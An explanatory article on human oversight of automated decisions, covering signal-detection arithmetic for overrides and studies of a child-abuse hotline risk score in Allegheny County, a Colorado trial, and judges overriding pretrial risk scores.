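# Human oversight of AI decisions under incomplete information

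## What an overseer does and what information can be missing

In human oversight of automated decisions, a person monitors a computer system's decisions and can change or stop them. Hospitals use it for software that reads scans, courts for scores that estimate a defendant's risk, and carmakers for vehicles that steer themselves. European law requires it for AI systems classed as high-risk. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. They consider it effective if harm becomes less likely or less severe.

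An overseer is a person with the authority to check, change or stop an automated system's decisions while the system is in use. An override is an overseer's decision that differs from what the system recommended or was about to do.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that overseers can reliably reduce risk only if they have the power to change what happens, know enough to recognise the danger and what would avert it, control their own actions (which includes staying attentive), and intend to do the job properly. Advisors in Polish employment offices often lacked the power. From 2014 to 2019, the offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Advisors had the formal right to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025),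 a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). Even advisors who had plenty of time and were free to override the algorithm would have had to work out which classifications were wrong.

### Three arrangements

In the first arrangement, which specialists call having a human "in the loop", a person approves every case before anything happens. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, give the example of software that screens patients for a clinical trial. A researcher then checks its selections against each patient's health and medical history.

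A person can instead monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong ("on the loop"). Kandikatla and Radeljić give the example of software that processes reports of non-serious side effects on its own and flags the ones it cannot handle. This saves a great deal of labour, but the overseer needs a signal that draws attention to the right cases. The difficulty, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), is that this signal must separate a bad action from one that is merely unusual.

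In the third arrangement, "over the loop", people set the system's objectives and rules, let it run, and audit the results in aggregate. One team can supervise millions of decisions this way, but it is slow to discover harm to an individual.

The meanings of these labels vary. Kandikatla and Radeljić use "human-in-command" for ultimate authority over a system's objectives, but in their clinical example a researcher approves, modifies or rejects the system's recommendations, which looks much like the first arrangement. What the person actually does is a safer guide than the label. A hospital may use several arrangements at once. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, software flags possible bleeding in brain scans, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change.

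People also shift from one arrangement to another without anyone deciding that they should. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports on an analysis by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its coding agent, a program that writes and runs software for the user. Experienced users tended to move from approving each action to monitoring the agent as it worked, and they interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual.

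### Five gaps in what people and systems know

A hospital emergency department might use an AI system that reads each patient's vital signs, blood results and medical record, and recommends admission or discharge. A doctor sees the patient and decides. Information can be missing in at least five ways, and each calls for a different response.

**The doctor has information that the system lacks.** The system recommends discharge for an elderly man with stable readings. He has told the doctor that he stopped taking his heart medicine last week and lives alone, but neither fact is in the record. Facts that one party has and the other lacks are private information, and they are the best reason to have an overseer. A hospital can test whether its doctors have such information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) sets out a method. Analysts first calculate the best score that an ideal decision-maker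 could reach using only the system's inputs, then recalculate it with the humans' decisions as an added input. If the best score rises, those decisions carried information that the inputs lacked.

**The system detects something the doctor cannot.** Another patient looks well, but a faint pattern across dozens of laboratory values resembles the early stage of a serious infection. The system recommends admission, and the doctor has no way to see why. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models the value of the advice to a perfectly rational doctor as the expected loss when deciding alone minus the expected loss when deciding with the advice. This value grows as the system improves, and shrinks as the doctor becomes more expert or as the system's information overlaps more with the doctor's. It is never negative, so in this model, if access to advice makes people's decisions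 worse, the cause must be how they combine it with their own knowledge.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that real overseers still face. Organisations install automation because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. She wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task", a passage the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) quotes.

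**The overseer and the system both lack a fact.** Suppose a patient has taken a relative's blood-pressure tablets and told nobody, and the doctor and the system both conclude that she can go home. Their agreement should not reassure anyone, because both relied on the same incomplete record. Being able to override the system does not help, because the doctor has no reason to do so. Somebody has to find the missing fact by asking another question, ordering a test or observing her for a few hours.

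People are not good at noticing that they need to do this. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people who oversaw AI coding agents, reports that participants tested the code and looked over its results, but their checks did not reveal the decisive evidence of a hidden fault. Their confidence stayed flat across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

**The doctor cannot tell how reliable the system is for this patient.** Suppose the system is right 98% of the time, averaged over thousands of people. That average is a poor guide to its accuracy for a pregnant nineteen-year-old with a rare blood disorder if the training data included hardly anyone like her. A confidence score could help. Rules for deferral, in which the system passes a whole case to a person instead of deciding it, usually depend on such a score. But the EDPS warns that a system may register high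 uncertainty and continue anyway unless its designers have built in a mechanism for handing over.

Explanations do not reliably supply the missing information either. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short written cases. When the software's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately.

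Byun and Wilder (2026) offer a more hopeful theoretical result in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*. They study a decision-maker who does not know how good the AI's information is compared with their own. If the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the human's, the decision-maker can adopt strategies that guarantee complementarity, meaning that the person and the system together do better than either would alone. The condition is demanding, though, and a doctor at the bedside cannot check it.

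**Nobody learns whether the override was right.** The system recommends discharge, the doctor admits the patient anyway, and the patient leaves two days later in good health. The hospital cannot tell whether the admission prevented a crisis, because it cannot see what would have happened at home. Researchers use the term "selective labels" when outcomes are visible only for cases decided one way. The doctor gets no feedback to learn from, and the hospital cannot tell whether its overseers make good decisions.

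### Meehl's broken leg

The standard example of when to override a formula comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Any sensible person who then learns that the professor has just broken his leg will drop the formula's prediction. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that the data used to build it included too few cases, if any, to estimate their effect.

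This is such a good override because the fact is certain, the formula did not use it, and its effect outweighs everything the formula did use. The man who stopped taking his heart medicine comes close to meeting all three conditions. A doctor's feeling that a patient "seems a bit off" may reflect something real, but it doesn't clearly meet any of them.

Meehl and his colleagues argued that experts who are free to depart from a formula find too many "broken legs", or exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. His 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* gave good reason for this worry. It reviewed about twenty comparisons between experts who combined the facts of a case in their heads and statistical methods that combined them by rule. The statistical method did as well or better in every one, even though many of the equations were far from the best possible.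 In one comparison, the facts that went into the equation were impressions formed by psychiatric staff, so the staff may have been useful observers, but the formula was better at weighing what they observed.

The psychologist Gordon Allport had objected to this way of thinking. He considered it a fallacy to infer one person's chances of reoffending from the share of a group who reoffend, because each person is unique. He was partly right, as the broken leg example shows. But a doctor who sees thousands of patients will make fewer mistakes by following the method with the better record, unless the doctor can accurately pick out the exceptions. We need measurements to know whether overseers can do this.

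### Following too much and following too little

Automation bias means following a system's output, or failing to act because the system raised no alarm, without using other available evidence. In the hospital, a doctor might sign off a discharge without looking at the chart, or never examine a deteriorating patient because no alert appeared. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

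Experience does not remove the tendency to follow an AI's wrong suggestions. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly, and experienced readers were susceptible too. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found the same pattern when people took over the questions on which an AI's confidence was low, where a designer would most want independent judgement. The AI was wrong on 76 of these 122 questions, and seeing its outputs directly led participants to adopt the wrong answers more often than not.

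What overseers are shown seems to affect how accurately they judge. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of help for people judging factual accuracy. Some kinds helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong, so they produced no overall gain. Another kind, which included search results and a list of evidence, raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). One possible reason is that the search results and evidence were still useful when the verdict was wrong.

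Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which a person rejects a system's output when it is right and their own judgement is worse. It can come from distrust of the system or from overconfidence. Meehl's experts under-relied when they made too many exceptions. Telling overseers to be more sceptical will tend to reduce automation bias and increase under-reliance, so a hospital needs a way to measure both together.

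### Signal detection and a thousand cases

Signal detection theory describes any situation in which someone must decide from noisy evidence whether something is there. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for errors in AI outputs. The theory separates two properties of an overseer. Sensitivity is how well the overseer tells the system's errors from its correct outputs. Response bias is how readily the overseer intervenes, given the same evidence. A doctor who overrides every output catches every error but has no sensitivity, because the doctor overrides the correct outputs too.

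Suppose the admission system handles 1,000 patients and is wrong about 20. The overseer overrides 70% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones. Because there are only two options, each override either corrects an error or introduces one.

| | Overseer overrides | Overseer lets it stand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System wrong | 14 (error fixed) | 6 (error remains) | 20 |
| System right | 49 (new error) | 931 | 980 |

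After review there are 6 + 49 = 55 errors, whereas the system alone would have made 20. The overseer corrects 14 of the system's 20 mistakes but also overrides 49 correct answers, so 49 of the 63 overrides are wrong. The system's correct answers outnumber its wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a small rate of false overrides produces many new errors.

The overseer catches 14 errors, so to avoid increasing the total, they can wrongly override at most 14 of the 980 correct decisions, or about 1.4%. If the system were instead wrong in 100 cases out of 1,000, the same overseer would fix 70 errors and create 45, reducing the total from 100 to 75. An overseer whose performance stays the same can therefore go from useful to harmful as the system improves.

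Intervening less would help this overseer, but demanding stronger evidence before acting also lets more real errors through. In the standard version of the theory, which assumes that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, the overseer's sensitivity is about 2.2 (the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations). If this person became cautious enough to bring false overrides down to 1.4%, they would catch only about half of the errors, and the total number of wrong decisions would be about 24, which is still worse than with no review.

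*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses the theory to calculate the best threshold from how common errors are, how sensitive the detector is and what the different outcomes cost. The rule, applied to overrides, is:

best threshold = (correct outputs ÷ errors) × (cost of a false override ÷ cost of a missed error)

The threshold is how many times more likely the evidence must be if the system is wrong than if it is right. If a wrong override is as bad as a missed error, the threshold is 980 ÷ 20, or 49. An overseer with a sensitivity of 2.2 who applied this threshold to 1,000 patients would override the system in about 7 cases and reduce total errors only from 20 to about 17.

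Review is much easier to justify when a missed error does more harm than a false override. Suppose it does ten times as much, perhaps because a missed error sends a dangerously ill patient home while a false override only fills a bed. If a false override counts as 1 unit of harm, the system alone causes 200 units. The original overseer, with 6 missed errors and 49 false overrides, reduces the total to 109, even though there are more mistakes overall. The break-even false-override rate rises tenfold, to about 14%. For the overseer who wrongly overrides 5% of correct answers, review reduces total harm once a missed error is more than 3.5 times as harmful as a false override.

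In a real emergency department, the harm from a wrong override depends on its direction. A doctor who wrongly overrides "discharge" wastes a bed, while one who wrongly overrides "admit" may let a patient die, so using a single threshold for both would be a mistake. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) reaches the related conclusion that a person working with an alarm system should use one threshold when the alarm has sounded and another when it has not.

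*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that measuring accuracy and agreement with the AI does not reveal whether a system's design has shifted how much evidence people require, and that expertise in the field does not protect against such a shift. Speed and confidence are also poor substitutes for sensitivity. In one of the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

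Better interfaces also cannot supply evidence that nobody has. If neither the doctor nor the system knows about the blood-pressure tablets, the resulting error looks like a correct answer at any threshold. We know the 70% and the 5% in the example only because the example stipulates which 20 answers were wrong. A real hospital can quickly count its overrides, but it needs patient outcomes to find out how many were right. For patients whom its doctors admitted against the system's advice, it will never see what would have happened at home.

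## Child-abuse hotline workers and a risk score

Since August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a computer-generated risk score to help staff decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. It was the first tool of its kind in child welfare, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, and the county was still using it in late 2026. The hotline worker has information from the caller that the score lacks, while the score draws on years of government records that nobody could read during a phone call.

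### From the phone call to the decision

The hotline takes calls from people such as teachers, relatives and neighbours. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of physical or sexual abuse, so the score plays no part in those cases. Staff decide whether to investigate reports of neglect, truancy or parental drug use, which make up about 82% of the total, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024).

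A call screener writes up the allegation, looks up the family in the county's databases and runs the tool. The tool uses hundreds of pieces of data about the children and adults in the report, including criminal records, behavioural-health records and earlier contact with child welfare. The first version, which ran until late 2018, also used records of public benefits. It had two statistical models: one estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and the other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate.

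The software converted each estimate to a number from 1 to 20 and displayed only the highest number for any child in the report. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two children, one scoring 1 and 15 on the two models and the other 10 and 3. The screener sees a 15, which counts as high risk.

A supervisor then reads the screener's report and recommendation, looks at the score, and makes the final decision. If the foster-care score is 18 or higher, a label marks an investigation as mandatory, but the supervisor can override it and must document the reasons for doing so.

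The timing of the score matters because a screener who has already formed a view can compare the score with it. Cheng and colleagues say screeners make their recommendation before running the tool. But *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), based on observations of the same office, describes the score as one of the things screeners use to reach their recommendation.

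The first version of the tool used nothing that the caller said. The second added the type of allegation, such as "caregiver substance abuse", but a category cannot convey how frightened a child sounded. Screeners had often relied heavily on the allegation because they had to decide quickly and could not digest the records in time, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), a report on the second version's methods. The county built the tool to correct that reliance.

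### What screeners know and what they guess

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. One screener described a case in which the score seemed high mainly because the software had counted the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another case, the score was low, but the caller had given worrying details about a visiting relative, and staff chose to investigate. Screeners also discounted high scores when they believed feuding parents were reporting each other, because repeated reports can push the score up.

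The jailed father comes close to Meehl's broken leg, because his absence is certain and cancels something the formula relied on. Other corrections are less secure. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a GroupLens blog post by members of the same research team, quotes a worker who said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". That may be true of a particular parent, but the tool already used criminal history, so the worker was reweighing a known fact instead of adding a new one. Meehl's evidence suggests that experts weigh known facts worse than formulas do.

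Most of the staff knew very little about how the tool worked. The county had deliberately told them little, for fear that they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. To learn more, they made a game of guessing the score before it appeared. Some ran the tool with a family member left out, then put the person back and compared the two scores. Their guesses were often good, but some scores still surprised them. This ignorance makes oversight harder, because a screener who does not know whether the score includes the father's record cannot tell whether to correct for it.

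### Wrong scores that nobody flagged

For about the first year and a half, the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. When the software queried the county's databases during a call, some queries wrongly returned zero, so the calculation left out parts of the family's history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) treated this fault as a natural experiment. They recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with the scores staff had seen. Most of the displayed scores were the same as the corrected ones or close to them, but some were far off.

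Staff resisted scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. When the correct score made an investigation mandatory, they investigated at about the same rate whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

Scores that were too high had more influence than scores that were too low. Staff investigated 66% of reports that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. Below the highest scores, staff showed little sign of discounting numbers that were too high. The rules may have contributed to this difference, since staff needed no special approval to ignore a low score.

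The investigators' findings suggest that staff were right to distrust the low scores. Among investigated families in the 11 to 15 band, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers may not have noticed the errors. A screener who reads a long history of neglect and then hears an alarming call will want to investigate regardless of whether the score is 6 or 16. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it was important that staff could still see the original records and had learned to do the job without a score. Staff with that experience become less common over time. Of the nine screeners in Kawakami and colleagues' study, four had never done the job without the tool.

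Workers' good decisions on individual cases did not get the tool repaired quickly. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have spotted the fault itself if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. But workers might equally have trusted the displayed data and stopped checking the records.

The comparison is weakened because the fault depended on what was in a family's records, so it did not affect families at random. A family whose score was wrongly low probably had more history than a family that correctly received the same score, and the two may have differed in other ways too.

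### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Cheng and colleagues found that if the county had used the score alone, investigating every discretionary report that scored 15 or more, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points. The workers' actual decisions, made with the tool, produced a gap of 9 points.

The county then sent the researchers corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) redid the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

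| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone (15 or more) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The gap between Black and white children in the workers' own decisions barely changed when the tool arrived. The workers reduced the disparity only in comparison with full automation, which the county never adopted. The comparison is still useful because it suggests how full automation would have affected the disparity. Using a different method, Rittenhouse (2026) found that the tool did reduce the racial gaps in both investigations and removals from home.

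In the corrected data, following the score alone would also have led to investigations of many more children of both races, which might explain part of the larger gap but does not seem to explain all of it. Under a stricter rule, investigating only the "mandatory" reports would have covered about a quarter of the children and still produced a gap of 11.7 points (32.5% against 20.8%).

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a gap may not be a mistake. If children in one group face more danger, a fair system might investigate more of them. To find out whether the workers' choices were better as well as more equal, we need a way to tell good decisions from bad ones.

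### Why later case outcomes are a poor answer key

Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as correct if the county removed the child from home within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months. They counted a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. By this measure, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children in the first dataset, and the workers were right for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the workers did better, at 50.4% compared with 48.4% for the score. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate.

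A screener's decision also changes the outcome used to judge it, a deeper problem that better data would not solve. Suppose a screener sends an investigator to the home of a neglected toddler. The investigator finds the mother a place in a drug programme, the toddler is safe, and nobody reports the family again. Under this measure, the visit counts as a false alarm. It would have counted as a success if it had achieved nothing and a neighbour had phoned again a month later. We also cannot see what an investigation would have led to for families that nobody investigated, which is known as the problem of selective labels.

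The workers also give more weight to whether the child is in danger now, while the tool estimates what may happen over two years. Stapleton and colleagues write that judging the workers by the tool's targets is like "evaluating a player's performance at a game they are not actually playing".

This objection is right about removals and repeat reports, which record what officials and callers do and only indirectly reflect what happens to children. But it should still be possible to evaluate the workers, because otherwise no evidence could ever count against them. A better test would measure harm using records from outside the child-welfare system and compare groups that differ only by chance.

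### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran such a test in one of Colorado's largest counties, with a similar tool from the same developers. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to review the latest reports. They read the caller's allegation aloud, looked up the family's history and talked until they all agreed on what to do. They investigated about 30% of reports.

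Between November 2020 and March 2022, a computer randomly assigned each household to one of two groups. After hearing the allegation, the hotline team could see a risk score from 1 to 20 for households in only one of the groups. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. The score estimated the chance of foster care within two years and did not use any information from the current allegation. Teams were free to ignore the score, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

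Grimon and Mills then tracked the children in statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the report. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. A difference at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if the score had no effect (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). All six kinds fell, though none of the declines was statistically significant on its own at the usual 5% level. This is fairly good evidence that the score reduced harm, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

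Repeat reports fell by only 5%, which was not statistically significant. Reports from police, whose information tends to be reliable, fell by 12.5%, while those from teachers and other education staff rose by 7.6%. Neither change was significant, but the difference is another reason to suspect that repeat reports are a noisy measure of harm.

When teams could see the score, they chose different children to investigate, but they did not investigate more children overall or more of those with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it had not. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also had less harm later when the score was visible. The difference was largest among uninvestigated children with a score of 20, whose later harm averaged almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean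 when the score was hidden and about 0.1 when it was visible.

The teams' meeting notes may help explain how this happened. When teams had the score, they were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new" or "prior". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the family's past, so the team could focus more on what had changed. Almost all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes contained a question mark or the word "unclear".

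This part of the evidence is only suggestive. The differences in wording are small, and the researchers chose the word groups with a theory in mind. They also cannot rule out that seeing any number would have prompted teams to think harder about the family's history. If the tool works partly by prompting that extra thought, this might help explain the result from Allegheny County, where staff investigated high-risk families at about the same rate even when the displayed number was wrong.

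The findings on race are less certain. When the score was hidden, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores. When the score was visible, the rates were comparable. But the trial included only about 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children.

Gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others shrank by 50% to 80%, but these changes were not statistically significant. Earlier drafts reported them as highly significant, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services repeated a version of that result in its summary. Grimon and Mills later traced the apparent significance to an error in how a software command handled the comparison.

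The trial had no group in which the score alone determined which children were investigated, because state law sometimes requires an investigation whatever the score is. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened in such a group, using assumptions that favoured the score. Children were still harmed slightly less when teams used the score, but the difference was not statistically significant. Using the score alone would also have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers chose without it, with no sign of less harm. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the score helped workers than that they improved on its decisions.

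## Judges who override pretrial risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The defendant has not yet been convicted, so the main question is whether they will return to court and avoid a new arrest before trial. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, demand money bail, or order detention. High bail often has the same effect as detention because the defendant cannot pay it.

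Many courts give judges a risk score based mainly on the defendant's age, criminal record and current charges. A judge may learn other things in court, such as that the defendant has just started drug treatment or has nowhere to sleep. On the child-abuse hotline, too, the worker knew some facts missing from the score and lacked others that it included. But courts can measure success more directly than the hotline could, because they record missed hearings and new arrests, which researchers call pretrial misconduct.

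### Why a needless detention leaves no trace

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants, releases 80 and detains 20. Twelve of the 80 commit misconduct, a rate of 15%. A detained defendant cannot miss a court date, so nobody learns how many of the other 20 would have behaved well if released. Because of this gap, known as the selective labels problem, the court's records would look the same whether all 20 detentions were mistakes or all 20 prevented misconduct.

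It also makes the judge hard to compare with a score. Suppose following the score would also mean releasing 80 people, including 70 whom the judge released. Of those 70, 8 commit misconduct. The judge jailed the other 10, and anywhere from none to all of them might have committed misconduct if released. The score's misconduct rate could therefore be anywhere from 10% (8 of 80) to 22.5% (18 of 80), a range that includes the judge's 15%.

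Many courts assign cases to whichever judge is on duty, which helps researchers work around the problem. Suppose a more lenient judge is assigned 100 defendants from the same pool and releases them all, and 20 commit misconduct. Since chance decided who saw which judge, the first judge's 100 defendants probably also included about 20 who would commit misconduct if released. Twelve were among the 80 she released, so about eight were among the 20 she detained, and the other 12 detentions were needless. The lenient judge's records also show how the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores behave after release. If ten of them commit misconduct, releasing defendants by score gives a misconduct rate of 12.5%, lower than the first judge's 15%.

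Kleinberg and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to bail in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, and calculated what would have happened if an algorithm had chosen which of them to jail until it matched stricter judges' jailing rate. The algorithm did substantially better than the judges. But this left open whether a judge who can see and override a score does better than the score alone.

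### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Software gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The scores were based on age, criminal history, current charges, and whether the defendant was already on probation, parole or pretrial release. In about 16% of cases, the defendant received the top score for a new arrest, and the software recommended detention.

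Judges also received a written report with facts not used to calculate the scores, including a detailed description of the charges, the defendant's race, address and telephone number, and notes from a pretrial officer, which might mention a threat to a witness or signs of mental illness. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The results may therefore not apply to courts where judges question defendants at length.

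Overrides were common. Judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the software recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

A judge might override a recommendation simply because she is more lenient than the people who designed it, which would not make her a worse predictor. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the score would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. No judge released everyone, so they estimated the misconduct rate under full release by fitting a line to the judges' misconduct and release rates and extending it to 100% release. They repeated this for the defendants below each score cutoff.

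About 90% of the judges did worse than the score, and about 10% did better. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random.

The 90% figure is fairly reliable, with a standard error of 6 points. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the score. If they had made those assumptions about every detained defendant without using random assignment, the share could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. The comparison with random choice is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be close to 40%.

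Judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after correction for statistical noise, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

### What the better judges did differently

The estimates were too noisy to rank individual judges, so the researchers separated those with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the score from the rest. Ill-informed guesses about which judges were in the stronger group would mostly have been wrong.

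Both groups overrode the score about equally often. Years of experience, political affiliation and legal training made no detectable difference to which group a judge was in. The one exception was that former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

Angelova and colleagues then built a statistical model for each group of judges, which predicted the group's release decisions using only the facts that the score used. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the score. The judges in the stronger group did better than their model, while those in the weaker group did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore probably came from how they used information that the score did not use.

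Weaker judges were more reluctant than stronger judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact helped much to predict misconduct. They were also more willing to release people when the pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, which did predict misconduct. Unlike a missing telephone number, a threat to a witness might be what Meehl called a "broken leg", a fact that justifies overriding a statistical prediction.

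Weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After they heard the case of someone accused of committing a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rates for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. Stronger judges' rates barely changed after such cases. Across all judges, the drop in releases did not detectably reduce misconduct among the people they released.

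In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less to race. They also imposed drug and alcohol conditions more often (by 9 percentage points) and money bail less often (by 10 points). Their results may therefore not come only from better prediction, because a judge who sends a defendant to drug treatment may prevent misconduct that the score correctly predicted.

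### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score uses age and nine facts about criminal history to estimate the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which means release without a deposit. The judge saw the score and recommendation in a randomly selected half of the cases. The analysis covered 1,891 first arrests.

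Random assignment allowed the researchers to compare needless cash bail in the two groups without knowing how much there was in either. Suppose each group has 100 defendants. On average, the same unknown number in each would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge releases 60 of these people on signature bonds without the score and only 57 with it, the score has led to three more needless demands for cash.

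The trial had no group in which decisions followed the score alone, but the researchers knew what the score recommended in every case. When the judge released someone for whom it recommended cash bail, the researchers could see what happened next. When the judge required cash bail from someone the score would have released, they couldn't see what would have happened under release, but this occurred in only about 8% of cases. They could therefore calculate a fairly narrow range for how the score would have performed.

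| Who decides | Defendants given cash bail | Errors compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 25.2% | |
| Judge with the score | 25.6% | No significant difference |
| Score alone | 35.9% | More needless cash bail, with no significant change in the number of risky releases |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it more often, in 75.5% of cases instead of 69.9%, but did not make the decisions more accurate. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, so the final analysis could differ.

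Whether the judge or the score is preferable depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) calculated that the judge alone was preferable if needless cash bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a violent crime. A person who thinks the violent crime is almost three times as bad as needless bail should therefore prefer the judge. Many people would consider it much worse than that, and for them the trial does not settle the question. None of the weightings the researchers tried clearly favoured the score.

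The two studies made different comparisons, so this result need not contradict the finding that most judges do worse than a score. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested how well the score ranked defendants by risk. In Dane County, following the score alone would have meant requiring cash bail from many more people than the judge did. The extra needless bail may have come from a strict cutoff as well as poor ranking, and a more lenient cutoff might have done better. The studies also involved different courts, scores and judges.

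Neither result suggests that giving judges a score greatly changes their decisions. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed the research on AI in criminal courts and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### When a recommendation makes a mistake more costly

Judges may follow a recommendation for reasons other than its accuracy. If a judge ignores a recommendation to detain and the defendant then commits a crime, people will ask why she ignored the warning. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built a mathematical model of this situation. In the model, departing from a recommendation costs the decision-maker nothing if the decision turns out well, but makes a mistake more costly to them personally. For a judge who receives a recommendation to detain, the rule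 is:

highest risk she will accept = cost of needless detention ÷ (cost of needless detention + cost of misconduct + extra blame)

Suppose a needless detention does 1 unit of harm and misconduct by a released defendant does 3. Without extra blame, the judge releases anyone whose risk is 25% or less (1 ÷ 4), which is the best policy for the public. If she faces 6 more units of blame when a defendant she released against the recommendation commits misconduct, she releases only those whose risk is 10% or less (1 ÷ 10).

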